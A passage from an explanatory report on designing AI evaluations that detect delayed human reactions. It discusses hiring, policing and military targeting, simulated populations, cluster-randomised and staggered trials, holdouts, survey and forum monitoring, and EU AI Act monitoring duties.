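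People read the applications in these studies, so the results don't directly measure how applicants respond to an AI screener, but they suggest how one could fail. A screener trained on applications from 2021 would have learned that a well-tailored proposal predicts good work, and by 2024 it would have given high scores to proposals generated with one click. Testing it on more data from 2021 would not have revealed the problem. Retraining it on new data would teach it to ignore the writing, but would not restore the information that the writing used to provide about applicants' ability.

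### Comparing the reactions

| | Who could react | How fast | What researchers or operators measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting in Somalia and Iran | Residents, armed groups and governments | Unknown for AI-assisted strikes | Staff, targets struck and civilian deaths |
| Predictive policing | Residents and offenders | Unknown, though the records change daily | Crime and police records |
| Job applications | Applicants, then employers | Months | Each side's behaviour, before and after the change |

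Hiring is the only one of the three areas where these sources measured how both sides adapted. This is partly because Freelancer.com had stored every application, price and hiring decision since well before ChatGPT and let outside researchers use them, so nobody had to plan the study in advance. Applicants also had little reason to hide what they were doing, and a proposal is easy to compare with one from two years earlier. In targeting and policing, reactions are harder to measure because insurgent groups hide their recruits and residents who decide not to call the police leave no record.

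People may also react more slowly to targeting and policing systems than applicants did in hiring. An applicant can start using a writing tool in minutes, at almost no risk, and learns within days whether it worked. Someone who wants to resist an army or avoid the police faces much greater danger and may need help from others, so a reaction could take longer or never happen. Applicants made the old signal less reliable by copying what employers valued, not out of hostility towards them. An evaluation that looked only for protests or complaints would have missed this change.

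More data from a military or police force would not be enough to evaluate its use of AI if that institution decides what goes into the records. Airwars could count deaths in Somalia independently of the US military, but it could not identify which strikes used AI. In Oakland, public-health surveys gave researchers an estimate of drug use that did not depend on where officers had patrolled. Repeated surveys of residents' trust in the police, or of how often they report crimes, could likewise measure their reactions without relying on police records.

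## How to design an AI evaluation that catches delayed reactions

To detect delayed reactions, evaluators have to start before a system is in use, because most comparison groups can't be set up afterwards. The table lists the main designs in roughly the order an evaluator would use them.

| Design | What it can detect | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible reactions | Nothing by itself, but it sets the evaluation horizon | Interviews with staff and affected people | Omits reactions nobody imagined |
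| Simulated population | Further reactions to add to the list | Computing, and interviews if the simulation copies real people | Plausible answers that differ from what people do |
| Randomising whole communities | Reactions that spread from person to person | Many more participants | Too few communities to detect small effects |
| Varying the share exposed | Spillover within a community | More communities | People cross community borders |
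| Staggered rollout | How the effect changes over time | A slower launch | The comparison group disappears |
| Long holdout | Lasting effects | Some people go without the system | People in the holdout get a similar system elsewhere |
| Independent surveys | Changes the operator doesn't record | Repeated fieldwork | People drop out or answer guardedly |
| Monitoring public reports | Reactions nobody predicted | Low | Unrepresentative people and no comparison group |

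### Listing who could react

Suppose a government plans to introduce the fraud-detection system from the earlier example, which flags suspicious benefit claims. Before the launch, evaluators list who could react, how and when (the timings are invented for this example).

| Who | Possible reaction | When it might begin |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Stop checking claims by hand, or ignore the alerts | First month |
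| Dishonest claimants | Learn which wording the system flags | Third month |
| Honest claimants | Stop applying after a false accusation | Third month |
| Advice groups and lawyers | Coach claimants or challenge decisions in court | Sixth month |

The staff who use a system belong on the list too. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used hospital program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those who had sepsis. Staff who get so many alerts may start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

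An evaluation should run long enough to capture the slowest reaction that could change the decision. Suppose dishonest claimants begin to adapt after three months, and half of the full effect appears in the next four. If the effect grows like those on online platforms, with the remainder halving every four months, it reaches 94 per cent of its final size 16 months after adaptation begins. The evaluation should then run for 19 months. This estimate may be wrong, but it gives evaluators a prediction they can test.

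Any list of reactions will be incomplete. Regular written accounts from local offices, like the contextual assessments Connable proposed for Afghanistan, could reveal some of the missing ones.

### Trying the system on a simulated population

Evaluators can also ask a language model to respond as many different people would. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, used a survey of Canadians' skills to create 3,200 simulated adults and had them rate 20 policies in Canada's national AI strategy. In the upper half of the scale were 99.5 per cent of the ratings for support, but only 56.4 per cent of those for personal benefit. Among simulated adults modelled on people who had never used a digital device, the figure for personal benefit was 12.3 per cent. An evaluator might therefore check whether such people sign up for the free training that the strategy promises. Das and colleagues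 do not treat the ratings as estimates of Canadian public opinion.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that such agents are accurate. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. An earlier version of the study, which Das and colleagues cite, reported that the agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

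The latest version uses a newer model. Agents given a person's interview matched that person's answers 69.4 per cent of the time, and agents given both the interview and survey responses matched them 72.8 per cent of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the agents matched people's answers 87 and 92 per cent as often as people did themselves. But always guessing the most common answer would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent as often as people repeated their own answers.

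The agents were less accurate at predicting what people do. Park and colleagues also had participants play five games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than guessing the average choice for everyone (0.28). In five social science experiments, the agents mostly ranked the effects correctly but typically exaggerated their size almost fivefold.

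A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still mispredict a policy's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a simulation of 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages in 62 countries. Across countries, the realism of the answers barely correlated (0.10) with how accurately they predicted the messages' effects. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers often made these predictions worse. In one model, it raised the error in the predicted effect on people's actions from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

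Li and Ji found that the simulated people also acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulation. This matters because evaluators need to predict actions. The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, a 2026 paper, reports that its method correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model. But predicting how young and old people's opinions differ doesn't show that the method can predict the effect of a policy.

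Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers in 19 new studies with those of AI agents, each of which had been given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The average correlation between a person's answers and their agent's was only 0.20, and the agents varied less than the people. A simulation with too little variation can miss a reaction that starts with a few unusual people. If 2 per cent of claimants would work out how to deceive the fraud system and then tell others, a simulation of average claimants would contain none of them.

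The results can also be unstable. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which answers shifted when the prompt changed. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) warns that results can depend on the order in which a model generates the simulated people. More detail about each person may not help. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models people's age, income and other characteristics. The answers were no more accurate overall, and less accurate for some under-represented groups. Evaluators should therefore repeat a simulation with different prompts and models and report how much the results vary. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI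 Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, note that researchers often show a few convincing transcripts instead.

Researchers rarely test simulations against people's real reactions to a policy. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) used ten simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates to predict how Covid restrictions would change the time people spent at home and their visits to five other kinds of place. The simulation's average error was 25.8 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for a statistical model. This advantage came entirely from its predictions for workplaces. Without them, the simulation's average error was 29.4 points and the statistical model's was 24.9.

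The agents had no memory of previous days, so they could not show a reaction building up. Koaik and colleagues also had to adjust the agents' answers to fit a year of real data. Without this adjustment, the average error was 78.3 points. Nobody has such data for a system that isn't yet in use. For now, a simulation is better at suggesting reactions to look for than at predicting their size. It is also fairly cheap. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total.

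### Randomising whole communities

Evaluators can choose at random which towns get the system first. If they randomised individual claimants, those with and without the system would share advice, which would change how both groups behave. Randomising whole towns keeps most of that advice within one group.

The disadvantage is that people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated people who would provide the same amount of information:

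effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of people and m is the number in each community. The within-community correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike people in one community are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are identical. With 200 people per community and ρ = 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so 10,000 people provide about as much information as 913 unrelated people.

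| Communities | People in each | Total people | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 913 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 955 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,826 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 5,128 |

Doubling the number of communities doubles the information an evaluation provides, whereas recruiting twice as many people from the same communities adds almost nothing. When the correlation between residents of the same community (ρ) is 0.05, a study of 50 communities can never provide more information than a study of 1,000 unrelated people, however many residents take part.

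If half of the 50 communities get the system, the smallest effect that the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 0.19 standard deviations. With 10,000 unrelated people, it would be about 0.06. The trial could therefore miss a small but widespread reaction.

The method also needs communities whose members mostly affect one another, such as schools or towns. It works less well for a chatbot whose users talk to people all over the world.

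### Varying the share of people exposed

Evaluators can measure spillover by varying the share of people who get the system in each community. Suppose a government offers jobseekers an AI tool that writes applications. The government randomly assigns each town a share of jobseekers to receive the offer (none, 20 per cent or 80 per cent), then randomly chooses who gets it within each town. The table uses invented numbers to show how many find work within three months.

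| Share offered the tool | Found work with the tool | Found work without it | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 48% | 38% | 40% |
| 80% | 41% | 36% | 40% |

The tool hasn't created any jobs. It helps some people get jobs that others would otherwise have got, and its advantage shrinks as more people use it. An ordinary trial in a town where 20 per cent of jobseekers had the tool would still show a gain of 10 percentage points. Evaluators can see that no jobs were created by comparing the town with towns that don't have the tool, where nobody gains or loses from it.

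This design gives less precise estimates, because dividing 50 towns among three groups leaves fewer in each. It also fails if many people look for work in neighbouring towns, because the tool then affects towns that don't have it.

### Staggering the rollout and keeping a holdout

In a staggered rollout, every community eventually gets the system, but in a random order. This lets evaluators see how the effect changes with time since launch. The design is easy to justify when a government can train staff in only a few towns at a time, because some towns would have to wait anyway.

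A careless analysis can make a delayed reaction look like evidence of success. Suppose the fraud system reduces false claims by 30 a month in its first year, but by the second year claimants have adapted and it increases false claims by 10 a month.

| False claims a month | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, with the system from year 1 | 100 | 70 | 110 |
| Town B, with the system from year 2 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

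In year 2, false claims fall by 30 in town B and rise by 40 in town A. An analyst who used town A as the comparison group would conclude that the system prevents 70 false claims a month. To avoid this error, analysts should compare each town only with towns that don't yet have the system. But no such towns are left in year 2, so it would be hard to tell the reversal in town A from a national rise in fraud.

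A rollout in four stages, six months apart, has the same problem, because the first towns can be compared with the last for only 18 months, one month short of the 19-month horizon. Keeping some towns as a holdout for the full 19 months solves this.

A small holdout gives less precise estimates. In the trial with 50 communities of 200 people, holding out only five communities raises the smallest reliably detectable effect from 0.19 to 0.31 standard deviations. A holdout also becomes less useful if its clerks start using a similar commercial product on their own.

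The holdout should keep whatever the institution would have used without the AI system. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which often consists of manual rules and staff discretion.

### Watching for reactions after launch

Independent surveys can measure reactions that the operator doesn't record, such as eligible people who have stopped applying for benefits. Schwartz and colleagues recommend recruiting people who don't use AI, because a system can affect them too. Interviewers can use endorsement experiments when honest answers could be risky for respondents. Surveys have to follow people who stop using the system as well as those who continue, or they may miss the people it harmed.

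Open-ended monitoring is meant to detect changes that nobody thought to ask about. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using software that grouped them by topic without a preset list. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

Dai and colleagues then worked out how early someone could have noticed the change. Their method allows for a 5 per cent increase in how common a topic is, and raises an alert when the increase is significantly larger than that. It could have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the emotional effects of its product.

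The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, because they already knew that therapy was an important topic. When the method used only the topics it had identified by March 2023, it never raised an alert about therapy. Posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would also have triggered an alert at about the same time as the therapy alert, and it would not have been obvious what either one meant.

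Posts are also a poor measure of how many people do something. Posts about programming, for example, became less common, plausibly because that use was no longer new. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and the forum has no comparison group. A rise in posts is a reason to start a survey or an experiment, which could estimate how many people a change affects and what caused it.

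### Deciding in advance when to stop

Evaluators who watch results as they arrive can be tempted to stop when they look good. If a system has no effect and evaluators test it ten times during a trial, each time at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 per cent. If they plan the ten tests in advance, they can use a significance level of 0.5 per cent for each, which keeps the total chance below 5 per cent. Dai and colleagues used sequential tests, which limit the chance of a false positive however often someone checks.

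Delayed reactions are a reason to act sooner on bad results than on good ones. The government might agree to pause the fraud system if towns that use it have significantly more false claims than the comparison towns. But it would not extend the system to the holdout before month 19 just because the first six months looked good. If a system prevents deaths, waiting does much more harm, and a strong early result could justify ending the holdout.

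The plan should also cover how to withdraw the system, because withdrawal can itself cause a reaction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about the change in about a week. At least 30.5 per cent of those posts involved emotional uses of ChatGPT. Withdrawing a system gradually would give people time to adjust and let evaluators ask them how they were doing.

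### Existing frameworks and laws

Schwartz and colleagues' CIRCLE framework covers much of this process in six stages. Evaluators ask people in a setting what matters to them, design tests of those concerns, run them with real users, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers and continue monitoring. In their example, teachers worry that they and their students will rely too much on a chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into something they can count, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz before using it.

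CIRCLE remains a research proposal, and the example is hypothetical. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated tests and may be too demanding for many teams to carry out alone. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas have since used CIRCLE to plan field tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

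The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has piloted a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In its field tests, people used chatbots for everyday tasks such as planning a meal, and filled in a questionnaire after each one. They said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but the tests ended too soon for NIST to learn whether they did (NIST, 2025). NIST could find out cheaply by asking the same people a week later. The pilot report describes ARIA as still under development, and NIST is working on how to measure uncertainty and cover more settings.

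Article 72 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

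Article 72 is mainly meant to check that a system still complies with the Act. It doesn't require a comparison group, so a provider could meet it without learning whether the system had changed people's behaviour. It also exempts sensitive operational data held by police, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

### Objections to long evaluations

A long evaluation can deprive people of a useful system. Suppose the fraud system would prevent 30 false claims per town per month. Keeping it out of five of the 50 towns for 19 months, as a holdout, would let through 2,850 false claims. But if the effect reverses and the system adds 10 false claims a month in each town, using it in all 50 would add 500 a month, which would exceed 2,850 in less than six months. Whether a holdout is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely a reversal is and how long the institution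 would take to notice it without a holdout.

Developers may also replace a model before the results arrive. OpenAI first moved to retire GPT-4o 15 months after its release, so a 19-month trial of that model alone would have outlasted it. Evaluators can instead randomise access to a service and all its updates. The result will show what happened to people who kept using the service, which is often what a school or government needs to know, though not which version caused an effect. Recording the date of each update can help explain sudden changes. A surrogate index from past trials could give an earlier forecast, but only of reactions that have begun to show in the early data.

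Operators often control the data and may not want to share them. Randomising towns reduces this problem, because outsiders need only their own measurements and a list of the towns that got the system. An auditor could check a sample of claims in each town without seeing the software or its logs. The government should therefore give the list and the analysis plan to an independent body before the launch. This won't work if the use of AI is secret, as in the American strikes in Somalia.

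Nobody should randomly choose people to kill to evaluate a targeting system, but researchers can use chance variation that occurs anyway, as Dell and Querubin did with the rounding of hamlet scores and Rigterink did with leaders who escaped drone strikes. Armies could make such studies easier by recording which strikes used AI, saving the software's exact scores, and logging strikes that bad weather prevented.

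Armies could also randomise help when there isn't enough for everyone. For example, if ISAF had visited a random selection of the Afghan families harmed by strikes, researchers could have measured how much an apology or payment changed the families' support. This would not measure the effect of the strikes themselves.
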